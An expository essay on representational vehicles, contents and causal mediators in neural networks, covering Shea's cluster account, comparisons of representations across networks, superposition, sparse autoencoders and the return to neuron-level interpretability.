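# Representational Vehicles, Contents and Causal Mediators in Neural Networks

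## Vehicles and contents: the basic distinction

A representational vehicle is an internal structure or state of a system that carries a content. The content is what the vehicle stands for, which may be an object, a property, a relation or a whole proposition. Philosophers of mind developed these terms for thoughts and brains, and some researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks. People design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody decides in detail what it learns, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of the trained network to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as characterising how a model computes its output, whereas behavioural testing only records which outputs follow which inputs.

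A researcher who reports that a network represents dogs is claiming both that something inside the network does the representing and that it stands for dogs, rather than furry things or four-legged things. The researcher can be right about one claim and wrong about the other. Understanding either claim first requires knowing what is inside a network.

### Inside a network

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The unit computes this number by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple function, which in many networks just replaces negative sums with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still change with every input.

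An activation vector lists the activations of all the units in one layer for one input. If a photograph produces activations of 3 and 1 in a layer of two units, its activation vector is (3, 1). This vector is a point in a plane, and the plane is the layer's activation space. Real layers often have thousands of units, so their activation spaces have thousands of dimensions. A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units. In the two-unit example, the photograph's value along the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A single unit is the direction that puts all the weight on that unit.

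Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. At each layer, attention heads carry information from some positions to others, and then a block of ordinary units, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some rescaling,

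h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have added their part. So the stream at any layer equals the starting vectors for the tokens plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added since, and analysts can credit parts of the sum to particular components. From the last vector the model computes probabilities for the next token.

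Analysts can also intervene on a network by setting an internal value by hand and running the rest of the network from there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use the example of a chat model refusing a harmful request. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. They may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both. To test this, an analyst can replace the layer's vector with a different one, leave the remaining computation alone, and compare how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, the layer makes a difference to refusal, at least on the prompts in the test. Joshi and colleagues would not conclude that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new tricks that users invent to get round refusals. Still, neuroscientists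 usually can't get evidence this strong. An analyst can change a single number in a network, whereas stimulating or silencing nerve tissue often affects a whole region at once, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, their review of how different fields talk about representation.

### The line and the river

A walker's map has a blue line on it. The line itself, a strip of ink half a millimetre wide, is the vehicle, and its content is that a river runs through this valley. A sentence in a guidebook could carry the same content, and on another map the same blue line might stand for a bus route. The map can also be wrong. If the surveyor made a mistake and there is no river, the ink is the same and the line still stands for a river at that spot.

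The distinction was already familiar when Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, opened with the words "We all know about the vehicle/content distinction" and referred to earlier work by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Ruth Millikan. Hurley takes vehicles to be the events, processes or states that causally explain a particular thought, and warns against reading properties of the content into the vehicle, or the other way round. A blue line on a map can represent a river without being wet. The mistake is more tempting with thoughts, because they have a structure rather like that of sentences. A person who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Defenders of a "language of thought" concluded that the brain must contain sentence-like symbols. Connectionists, who explain the mind with neural networks, allowed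 that a network without such symbols might be able to produce these thoughts. Hurley objected to settling the matter in advance, because requiring the structure of the content to reappear in the vehicle looks like a confusion of the two.

The same warning applies to artificial networks. A vector that represents largeness need not be long, and a network might represent that Paris is the capital of France without having a part that represents Paris next to a part that represents France.

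In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, Williams (2024) explicitly applies the distinction to neural networks. In an image classifier, the contents are things like dog heads, curves or having fur, and the vehicles may be the activations of certain units, or regions and directions in activation space. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output, while the content is the task-relevant external condition that makes sense of this causal chain. One could follow all the arithmetic from the pixels to the label "dog" without mentioning dogs, but that would not explain why the arithmetic tends to classify dogs correctly.

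It is less clear whether the content must lie outside the system. Baker and colleagues allow a state to stand for another internal state, or for something that does not exist, like an imagined unicorn. This broader view seems better for language models, which often process text about things that do not exist.

### Two senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers seldom say "vehicle" or "content". They say "feature", and use it for both. Williams shows this by comparing passages from two influential papers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied individual units of the image classifier InceptionV1, mostly uses "feature" for something inside the network. It states that "Features are connected by weights", and weights connect units, not parts of the pictured object. Yet it also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", and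 those features are in the photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, to which a neuron may respond. But it also gives curve detectors, which are units, as an example, saying that they occur reliably in good vision models "and so are a feature".

Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the glossary of *Zoom In*, this is one "polysemantic feature", meaning a feature that responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues would count three features, because they define a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several features. The two groups differ only in their use of "feature", which refers to the one candidate vehicle in the first case and to the three candidate contents in the second.

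Elhage and colleagues recognized that "feature" was hard to define and considered three options. The first was any function of the input, but then a mixture like "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second was any property that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network could detect and humans do not yet understand. They tentatively chose the third, properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. This definition also identifies contents by their vehicles, which may be why the paper conflates the two.

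Usage has not settled since. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space and use "concept" for what it corresponds to. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, do the opposite: a feature is a pattern in the data, such as curvature, and its carrier is a "feature vector". Their equation for a layer keeps the pieces apart:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

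Here a(x) is the activation vector for the input x, the number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly pattern i is present in x, and φᵢ is the vector that encodes pattern i. The pattern itself, the content, appears in the equation only as the label i. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is just a subspace, a line or flat slice through the space of activations, and showing that it means anything requires separate evidence.

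A commenter on Williams's essay doubted that anyone would give up the word "feature", and considered its use for both vehicles and contents the milder of two confusions. The commenter thought it worse to mix up features that analysts find through local statistics with features that they find through their effect on the whole computation. That may be right, but it is a point about how to find vehicles, and it is hard even to state while "feature" can also mean represented content, such as a dog's head.

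### Two questions about one network

Distinguishing vehicles from contents separates two lines of research. In the first, researchers study what a model represents, such as whether a classifier is sensitive to dogs or just to fluffy-looking things. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. They also ask whether these models represent properties of the user, and if so, which ones. In the second, researchers study which part of the network does the representing. It might be a single unit or a direction that cuts across many units, in an early layer or a late one. Researchers may also want to know how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a fact.

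Progress on one question can leave the other open, and an old case from biology shows this in both directions. Baker and colleagues recall that researchers have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and brings about the snap at prey. So they have the vehicle, or at least its neighbourhood. What exactly it stands for is still in dispute. Other experiments work on the content with no look inside the animal. If frogs snap just as readily at cardboard cutouts that share only the rough shape and movement of a worm, then the frog presumably detects prey by those properties alone. (Even that inference fails if frogs process cardboard by some different route.)

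### Loose and strict senses of "representation"

"Representation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, it often means only the activations of a layer. Olah and colleagues define it as the vector space formed by the activations of all the neurons in a layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, places "representation" at the bottom of a scale of six claims. By its definition, a layer represents something if some decoder with access to the layer predicts that thing better than a specified predictor without access. Causal use is the fifth claim from the bottom.

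In this loose sense, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues treat this as one legitimate way of working among others. They see advantages in it, since computer scientists can study how a network arranges information without first arguing about what a representation is. The drawback is that a state needs very little to count as having a given content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

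The loose sense also does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image, and who then reaches to the left for an object on the right. This would naturally be described as the visual system misrepresenting where the object is. But the person's internal states depend on the object's position as reliably as before, so they carry the same information and there is no error in the loose sense. Similarly, if a brain area responds to faces and occasionally to electrical outlets that look like faces, then in the loose sense it correctly represents "face or outlet" every time.

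In the strict sense, a representation can be in error because it has a function. Williams and colleagues take a representation to be an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. If the area's function is to signal faces, it fails at that function when an electrical outlet activates it. The strict sense also requires the system to use the information, so carrying it is not enough, even in a convenient form. Output from the retina contains information about which object is in view, but it needs much further processing before the rest of the brain can act on it. Other states may hold relevant information in an easily readable form that nothing downstream ever reads. Theories of content address what gives a state with such a function one particular content.

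Both usages are acceptable, but it is a mistake to assert the strict claim on evidence that supports only the loose one. This is easy to do because both claims use the same word, and its meaning can shift within a single paper. Joshi and colleagues use the noun "representation" loosely, for activations that an analyst has re-expressed in more convenient coordinates. But they use the verb strictly when they list the conclusions that a successful prediction of refusal does not justify, the first of which is that the model "represents refusal here".

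### Mediators

A causal mediator is an internal variable through which an input affects the output. Analysts test for one by setting the variable to the value it would have had on some other input and checking whether the output changes.

A causal mediator need not represent anything. When someone fires a gun, the firing pin passes the effect of the trigger on to the cartridge, and its position reliably depends on the trigger, but it would be absurd to say it represents the trigger. The philosopher William Ramsey used this example, discussed in the essay *Representation Re-construed*, to argue against calling any reliable detector a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports that Ramsey considers such detectors mere "causal mediators" or "relay switches". Ward extends the point to the output side. When a motor neuron in the spinal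 cord fires, it causes a muscle to contract without representing the command to contract.

Ward lists several philosophers who find Ramsey's verdict on detectors too hasty. *Representation Re-construed* proposes instead that a reliable detector represents something if it is part of the mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour, where an organism is anything the observer sees as having goals. On this account, the frog's prey detectors are representations but the firing pin is not. Whether something is a representation also depends partly on the observer. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, and a language model might well be one too. Either way, showing by intervention that a variable is a mediator does not yet show that it has a content.

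Analysts do this because they hope to learn things that outputs alone do not reveal. Barez and colleagues list detecting intentions that do not show in a model's answers, such as deception, and gaining some assurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a behavioural test can confirm that an ability is present but not that it is absent. Analysts also hope to control what models do, but Barez and colleagues caution that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour.

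## What it takes to be a vehicle in a network

An analyst must identify an internal state before asking what it stands for. This is easy in a digital computer, because engineers have decided that voltages in one range count as 0 and voltages in another count as 1. Nobody makes such a decision for a trained network. The activations in its hidden layers, which lie between input and output, vary continuously, and an analyst could divide them up by unit, by direction, by region or in some other way. Most philosophical theories of content nevertheless treat the vehicles as given and go straight to what they mean. Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), criticises this habit and proposes a way of picking out vehicles in the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s. Shea later defended the proposal in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist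 systems* (2007).

### Four requirements

Shea starts from a sceptic who thinks there is nothing to find. On this view, a network gets its training examples right because it has enough adjustable weights to fit them, and that is all anyone can say about how it works. But many networks also give correct answers for inputs that they never met in training, and mere fitting would leave that a mystery. Shea therefore wants a description of vehicles to do four things:

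1. abstract from the weights and activation patterns of one particular network;
2. capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it does its task;
3. carry over to other networks trained on the same task;
4. help to explain why the network succeeds on new inputs.

A complete list of weights describes the mechanism very well, but it fits only one network. Two networks with the same layout and training examples usually end up with very different weights, because they start from different random values and may be trained on the examples in a different order. A table of inputs and correct outputs fits every network that does the task correctly, but it leaves out how any of them does it. A good description of vehicles has to apply to more than one network and still explain how they do the task.

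All of these requirements can be stated without saying what any state means. Shea also doesn't require vehicles to combine like words in a sentence, and Hurley likewise declined to decide in advance whether they must.

### One unit, one content

Single units are the obvious candidates for vehicles. In a classification network, the designer assigns each output unit a class, such as red or yellow. Researchers have often interpreted hidden units in the same way. They collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and treat what those inputs have in common as the unit's content. The layer as a whole then represents a mixture of these small contents, each weighted by its unit's activity. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption and blames it for the failure of many attempts to find content in networks.

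One problem is that the contents would be strange disjunctions. The polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, for example, would have to mean "cat face or car front or cat leg". Such contents seem very unlike those of ordinary thoughts, and some philosophers took this as a sign that our everyday talk of beliefs and concepts must be mistaken if minds are networks of this kind.

The assumption also leads to holism. Every pattern gets its content from all the units together, so adding or reinterpreting one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer. Two networks trained on the same task will then rarely have any content in common, even though the requirement of sharing was meant to ensure that they do. It also remains unclear why either network should do well on new inputs.

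Shea also argues from untrained networks. Their weights are random, but each unit still responds to some inputs more than others, so reading a unit's content off whatever activates it would give each unit some complicated content of its own. Shea treats this as a reduction to absurdity. The argument does count against that method, but it does not show that a single unit can never be a vehicle, and Shea allows that a hidden-layer cluster sometimes lines up with one unit. How often clusters line up with single units in today's much larger networks is an empirical question.

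### Clusters as vehicles

Shea proposes instead that the vehicles are clusters of points in activation space. To find them, an analyst trains the network, freezes its weights and runs the training examples through again. The analyst then plots the hidden-layer activation vector that each example produces, leaving out the few examples that the network still gets wrong. In many networks, these points form clusters whose members lie close to one another and far from the other points.

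Suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned to tell recordings of vowels from recordings of consonants. Three vowels from the training set produce the activations (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), and three consonants produce (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7). The centres of the two clusters are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The output unit subtracts the second activation from the first, and a positive result means "vowel". A new recording produces (0.85, 0.25), which is about 0.07 from the centre of the vowel cluster and 0.85 from the centre of the consonant cluster. The output is 0.6, so the network classifies the recording as a vowel. Although this exact pair of activations has not occurred before, it belongs to the same cluster as those of the old vowels, and the network classifies it in the same way.

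Shea offers a modest and a radical version of the proposal. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the cluster centres, and any other pattern is a combination of them. The training vowel at (0.7, 0.3) is about 0.83 times the vowel centre plus 0.17 times the consonant centre, so its content differs slightly from that of its neighbours. In the radical version, all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as all voltages below 1.4 volts might count as 0 in a computer. The difference between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.2) is then not part of the description.

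The radical version is neater, but it discards information that a later layer might use. Shea admits this, and would add a finer level of description wherever position within a cluster matters downstream. Some evidence suggests that these positions are far from random. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained 120 networks to sort colour samples into five hues and compared how they arranged the samples within each hue. The arrangements correlated at 0.66 on average, although the training rewarded only the choice of hue. The networks did not need these finer differences, so the result does not refute the radical version, but an analyst who ignored them would miss information that other parts of a larger system could use.

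Townsend also found that real clusters can be less tidy than those in philosophers' diagrams. Points tended to gather at the edges and corners of activation space, and neighbouring clusters sometimes had no clear gap between them. Shea concedes that clusters may have vague boundaries, which seems harmless if clear cases are common enough.

The classic case is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text. They measured the distances between the hidden-layer points for different inputs, joined each point to its nearest neighbour, joined the resulting pairs to their nearest pairs, and so on until they had a single tree. Hard "c" and "k" sounds were grouped together near the bottom, and the broadest division, at the top, separated vowels from consonants. Shea takes this division to be an intermediate classification that NETtalk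 makes in order to produce the right phoneme.

If the target outputs for vowels already resembled one another, however, that may be why the hidden layer grouped the vowels, and the example would be less impressive. This is less of a problem for another of Shea's cases, a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a text, with words coded as arbitrary strings of 0s and 1s. Its hidden layer came to group nouns separately from verbs, and animate nouns separately from inanimate ones. The network had feedback connections, so its activations depended on earlier words as well as the current one. For such networks, Shea extends the proposal from clusters to recurring processes, such as the stable patterns towards which the activations settle.

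### From new inputs to content

So far clusters are only a way of describing activations. Shea's case for giving them content starts from the network's success on new inputs, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The trained network correctly classifies new inputs whose encodings differ from every encoding in the training set.
2. These inputs land in hidden-layer clusters that the training inputs formed.
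3. So, at the level of clusters, the network carries out the same operations on the new inputs as on the old ones.
4. It is very unlikely to be chance that these operations go on giving correct answers.
5. The encodings are new, so the explanation must be some property that the new samples themselves share with the old ones and that matters to the task.
6. To explain the success by saying that the clusters keep track of this property is to attribute content to them.

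The first two premises are empirical, and Shea claims content only for networks that satisfy them. The fifth premise seems too quick. A new encoding has to differ from the old ones, but the difference may be very small. If one pixel of a training photograph changes, the network will probably classify it as before, and we can explain this by the similarity of the two encodings without mentioning what is in the photograph. Shea could fairly reply that this does not explain why similar encodings so often deserve the same answer, and that the reason lies in the things photographed. Still, the argument is more persuasive when the new inputs are unlike the old ones in raw form and share little with them besides the relevant property.

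The last premise could also be doubted, since a state can track something only in the loose sense that heart rate tracks excitement. Shea answers that clusters represent in a stronger sense, because they can be wrong. If a consonant in a noisy recording produces the point (0.75, 0.2), it lands among the vowels, and the network misrepresents it as a vowel. But what counts as wrong depends on the output layer, where the designer decided which answers are correct. Shea accepts that the hidden clusters have content only because the outputs already do, so the argument doesn't explain where the outputs' content comes from.

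### Is proximity the only way?

Activation patterns can be grouped in many ways. Shea takes clusters to be the vehicles because a network has to treat some inputs alike, and only proximity between two patterns ensures that the next layer treats them alike whatever its weights are.

A network that Townsend takes from the philosopher Feraz Azhar makes it possible to check this. It has two hidden units with activations h₁ and h₂, and one output unit that computes

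y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 with the same sign. The output's sign indicates one of two classes.

Part of Shea's claim is correct. If two points are a distance d apart, the sums inside the brackets can differ by at most d × √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6d, so points that are very close get very similar outputs. But points that are far apart can also get the same output. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.6) are more than 1 apart, a long way in a space where each activation runs from −1 to 1. The sum is 2.1 for both, so they produce the same output.

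Proximity is not always enough either. The points (0, −0.08) and (0, −0.12) are only 0.04 apart, but their sums are 0.06 and −0.06, so they fall into different classes. Their outputs are still close to each other, but if we multiply the weights and the 0.3 by 100, the sums become 6 and −6, and the outputs are almost exactly 1 and −1.

So proximity is a sensible guide for someone who knows only that the weights are not too large, but an analyst with a trained network knows much more. Shea grants that a layer can bring distant points together, and must do so at some stage if the network is to succeed. Shea also suggests a refinement called processing topography analysis, which measures the distance between two points by how differently they affect the next layer. This is a good idea, but it changes what the vehicle looks like in Azhar's network. The output there depends only on the value of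 2h₁ + 3h₂, so only a point's position along one direction matters, and two points at opposite ends of the space can share the same value.

Shea discusses directions in the form of principal components, a few directions that together account for most of the spread of the points. The worry is that many other sets of directions would account for the same points equally well, so Shea wants most of the chosen directions to correspond to regions that clusters occupy. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it presupposes that clusters have priority over directions, which the argument from proximity does not establish. Clusters are good candidates for vehicles in networks that form them, but the architecture allows other candidates too.

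### Comparing states across networks

A long dispute centred on the requirement that different networks can share vehicles. Paul Churchland had argued that concepts are similar in meaning when their activation vectors lie close together. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how this could work across different networks or different people. They argued that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. But saying when two dimensions mean the same thing, they objected, "is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

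Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed that one can compare layers by the distances between the points they produce, ignoring the dimensions. Suppose three colour samples produce the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) in a layer of two units. The distances between these points are 3, 4 and 5. If the same samples produce (1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 5) in a layer of three units, the distances are the same. The two layers therefore arrange the samples identically, and they would do so even if no unit in one corresponded to a unit in the other.

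Laakso and Cottrell tried this on trained networks that had to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each sample had measurements of how much light it reflected at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways. Three of the encodings, "real", "binary" and "gaussian", were different transformations of the light measurements. The fourth, "sequential", gave the network only the sample's number in the list, digit by digit, which was informative because the list was sorted by colour. For each pair of networks, they computed the distances between all the hidden-layer points in each network and correlated the two sets of distances.

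| Networks compared | Correlation of hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights, 3 hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Different encodings of the light measurements, 3 hidden units | above 0.8 |
| "Real" encoding throughout, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| "Real" against "sequential" encoding, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The result for different numbers of hidden units is the most impressive. Those networks were not simply reproducing the structure of the input, since their hidden-layer distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.232 on average. The results for different encodings are weaker than they first appear. The three encodings of the light measurements were already similar, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1, so the networks faced much the same problem. The sequential encoding was much more different, and its match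 was poor in the second experiment, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

They published a fuller study in 2000. As Shea describes it, they ranked all the pairs of samples from closest to most distant, then scored how well two networks' rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The networks had one to ten hidden units and between 1 and 96 input units, and they produced similar rankings unless they had fewer than three hidden units.

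Townsend later repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using networks with 2 to 25 hidden units, and found an average correlation of about 0.9 between those that sorted samples by hue. Other networks received the same samples but had to judge lightness or saturation. Average correlations between networks with different tasks ranged from 0.07 to 0.57. The shared arrangement therefore depends on what the networks learned to do, not just on the samples.

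Churchland welcomed the 1998 method and gave up the idea that the individual units supply the dimensions of meaning. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1999 that adding a unit to a layer adds a dimension to its space, and that contents with different dimensions cannot be identical, just as "wet and drinkable" is not the same content as "wet and drinkable and H₂O". They also argued that it makes no sense to speak of similar contents unless some contents could be identical.

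Shea replies that the first objection relies on the microfeatural assumption. If the vehicles are clusters, an extra unit need not add a content, because a layer of three units and a layer of ten can sort the samples into the same clusters. In reply to the second objection, Shea agrees that similarity requires the possibility of identity but sees no reason to rule identity out. Two clusters in different networks have the same content if the correct theory assigns them the same content, regardless of their positions relative to other clusters. Two networks could therefore have the same contents and still do badly on Laakso and Cottrell's test, because they arrange the same clusters differently.

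This is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore, but Shea also treats a high score as sufficient for sameness of content, which seems too generous. As Shea notes, two networks could place their points in the same arrangement without forming clusters. Even if both networks do form clusters, those clusters could differ in content. If every red sample in a set were bright and every blue one dark, a network that tracked hue and a network that tracked brightness could arrange the samples alike. Neuroscientists now use a very similar method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with networks, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has led researchers to incorrect inferences about mechanism. A high score is evidence that two networks share vehicles, but researchers still have to test what those vehicles respond to when properties that usually occur together are varied separately.

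### Can one find the vehicles by looking inside?

Shea has written that vehicles must be identifiable in internal terms, and later that their individuation is partly external. The thesis already shows how these claims can fit together, though they sound contradictory.

Vehicles have to be defined in internal terms because they are supposed to do causal work. We posit representations, rather than just describe behaviour, because we think something inside the system produces the behaviour, and does so stably over time. This is easiest to understand if the states that carry a given content have something physical in common. Shea therefore rejects vehicles that extend into the environment. (A written note can be part of someone's reasoning, but it is then a separate vehicle outside the head.) Clusters can be defined internally, since closeness in activation space depends only on the network's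 activations.

But closeness alone does not determine which regions to mark off. In the vowel example, one could draw a circle around any set of neighbouring points. Shea draws it around the points that correctly classified training examples produce. The boundaries therefore depend partly on facts outside the network, namely which examples it was trained on and what counts as classifying them correctly. Once the boundaries are drawn, one can specify the same regions by activations alone, but that doesn't explain why the boundaries are where they are.

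Shea's account has the rather odd consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether they have vehicles. One might have learned from recordings of speech, while the other came about by accident and was never trained. They will respond to every input in the same way, yet only the first has vehicles, because only the first has training examples from which to mark out clusters. Shea accepts that a network's history matters in this way. Someone who mainly wants to predict what the two networks will do has little reason to agree, but someone who wants to explain why the first is so good at recognising speech may well need its history.

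An analyst can draw boundaries from the weights alone, as Azhar does by dividing the hidden layer's activation space according to the output that each point produces. In the network above, the boundary is the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0. This method makes it clear where each region ends, but the regions include large areas that no real input reaches, as Townsend points out. They also follow the final classes, so a grouping that the outputs don't mark would not appear as a separate region. Shea takes NETtalk's vowels to be such a grouping. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) takes a related approach, describing an input by which of the network's units are switched on or off. But to find regions with a single meaning, it also had to group activations into clusters, which requires actual inputs.

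## Candidate vehicles in present-day networks

Shea's clusters suited networks with few hidden units and few training examples. A present-day language model has thousands of units in every layer and learns from trillions of words, so nobody can plot all its training examples and look for clusters. Researchers have tried several other candidate vehicles.

### Single neurons

The single neuron is the most convenient candidate because it is already a separate unit in the architecture. But the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly often have nothing obvious in common.

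The InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts has counterparts in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for some years most neurons seemed to be like this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls that Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 points for interpretability, and that an automated project at OpenAI in the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

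A polysemantic neuron is a poor vehicle for any one of the things it responds to. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, a later layer can't distinguish the two from that neuron's activation alone. The layer has to combine the activations of several neurons, which suggests that the combination is the vehicle.

### Directions and superposition

A weighted combination of neurons is a direction, so on this view the network has a direction for dogs, and an activation vector's value along it measures how strongly the network registers a dog. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, into the claims that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that each activation vector is a sum of a few such representations. In support, they list linear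 representations that other researchers have found in models for the pieces on an Othello board, the truth of an assertion, and the latitude and longitude of places.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably has to keep track of many more things than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store the extra contents by superposition, using directions that are not quite at right angles.

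Suppose a layer has two units, and the network stores red, round and shiny along three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

red = (1, 0), round = (−0.5, 0.87), shiny = (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect whether something is red, a later layer multiplies the activation vector by the red arrow, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It does the same for the other two arrows and then replaces negative sums with zero.

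| What is present | Activation vector | Readings for red, round, shiny | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and round | (0.5, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one property is present, the overlap produces only negative readings for the other two, and the cut removes them. When two are present, the network still identifies the right pair, but each reading is half as strong as it should be. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network can't distinguish the object from one that has none of the properties. Superposition therefore works well when properties seldom occur together. If each of these three appeared independently in 1% of inputs, a red object would have at least one of the other properties only about 2% of the time.

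The example also shows why neurons can be polysemantic. The first unit's activation is 1 for red things and −0.5 for round things and shiny things, so it responds to all three. An analyst who looked only at single units would find the properties mixed together, even though each property has its own direction.

In a real model, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that tries to find them. It turns each activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its number in the list. In the formulation that Engels and colleagues use, training adjusts two matrices, E and D, to make the following total as small as possible over many activation vectors:

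‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in ReLU(E·x)).

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of D are the learned directions. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, and the analyst sets λ to decide how heavily. (In practice researchers replace the count with a smoother quantity, because training needs gradual changes.)

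The penalty on the count strongly affects which directions an autoencoder learns. In the example above, it could rebuild every single-property vector exactly from the four directions right, left, up and down. But the vector for round would need two of them, 0.5 of left plus 0.87 of up, and the vector for shiny would also need two. With the three original arrows, each vector needs only one. The rebuilding error is zero either way, so the lower penalty favours the three arrows, which here are the directions that the network uses.

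When Anthropic's researchers applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, they got more than 4,000 directions, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. This is good evidence that directions can be easier to interpret than neurons. It is weaker evidence that the network uses these directions, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time, and a direction could help with that without affecting anything the model does.

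The rebuilt vectors also lose information that is evidently important to the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Good scores on the usual summary measures don't establish that the network learned the structure an autoencoder finds, because a network with random weights can preserve structure that was already in its input. Shea raised the same difficulty for reading contents off single units in untrained networks.

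### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Part of their case depends on where in the model one looks.

The vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream has one part for each neuron in the block. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by one fixed vector:

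MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is its fixed vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the sum runs over more than 14,000 neurons in each layer, while the stream that receives it has 4,096 entries.

The model applies its non-linear function to each neuron inside the MLP separately, so training may favor neurons that are individually useful. The residual stream has no similar step. Components write to it and read from it through matrices, so one could rotate its axes, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. We therefore have little reason to expect any particular entry of the stream, or of the MLP's output, to represent anything on its own.

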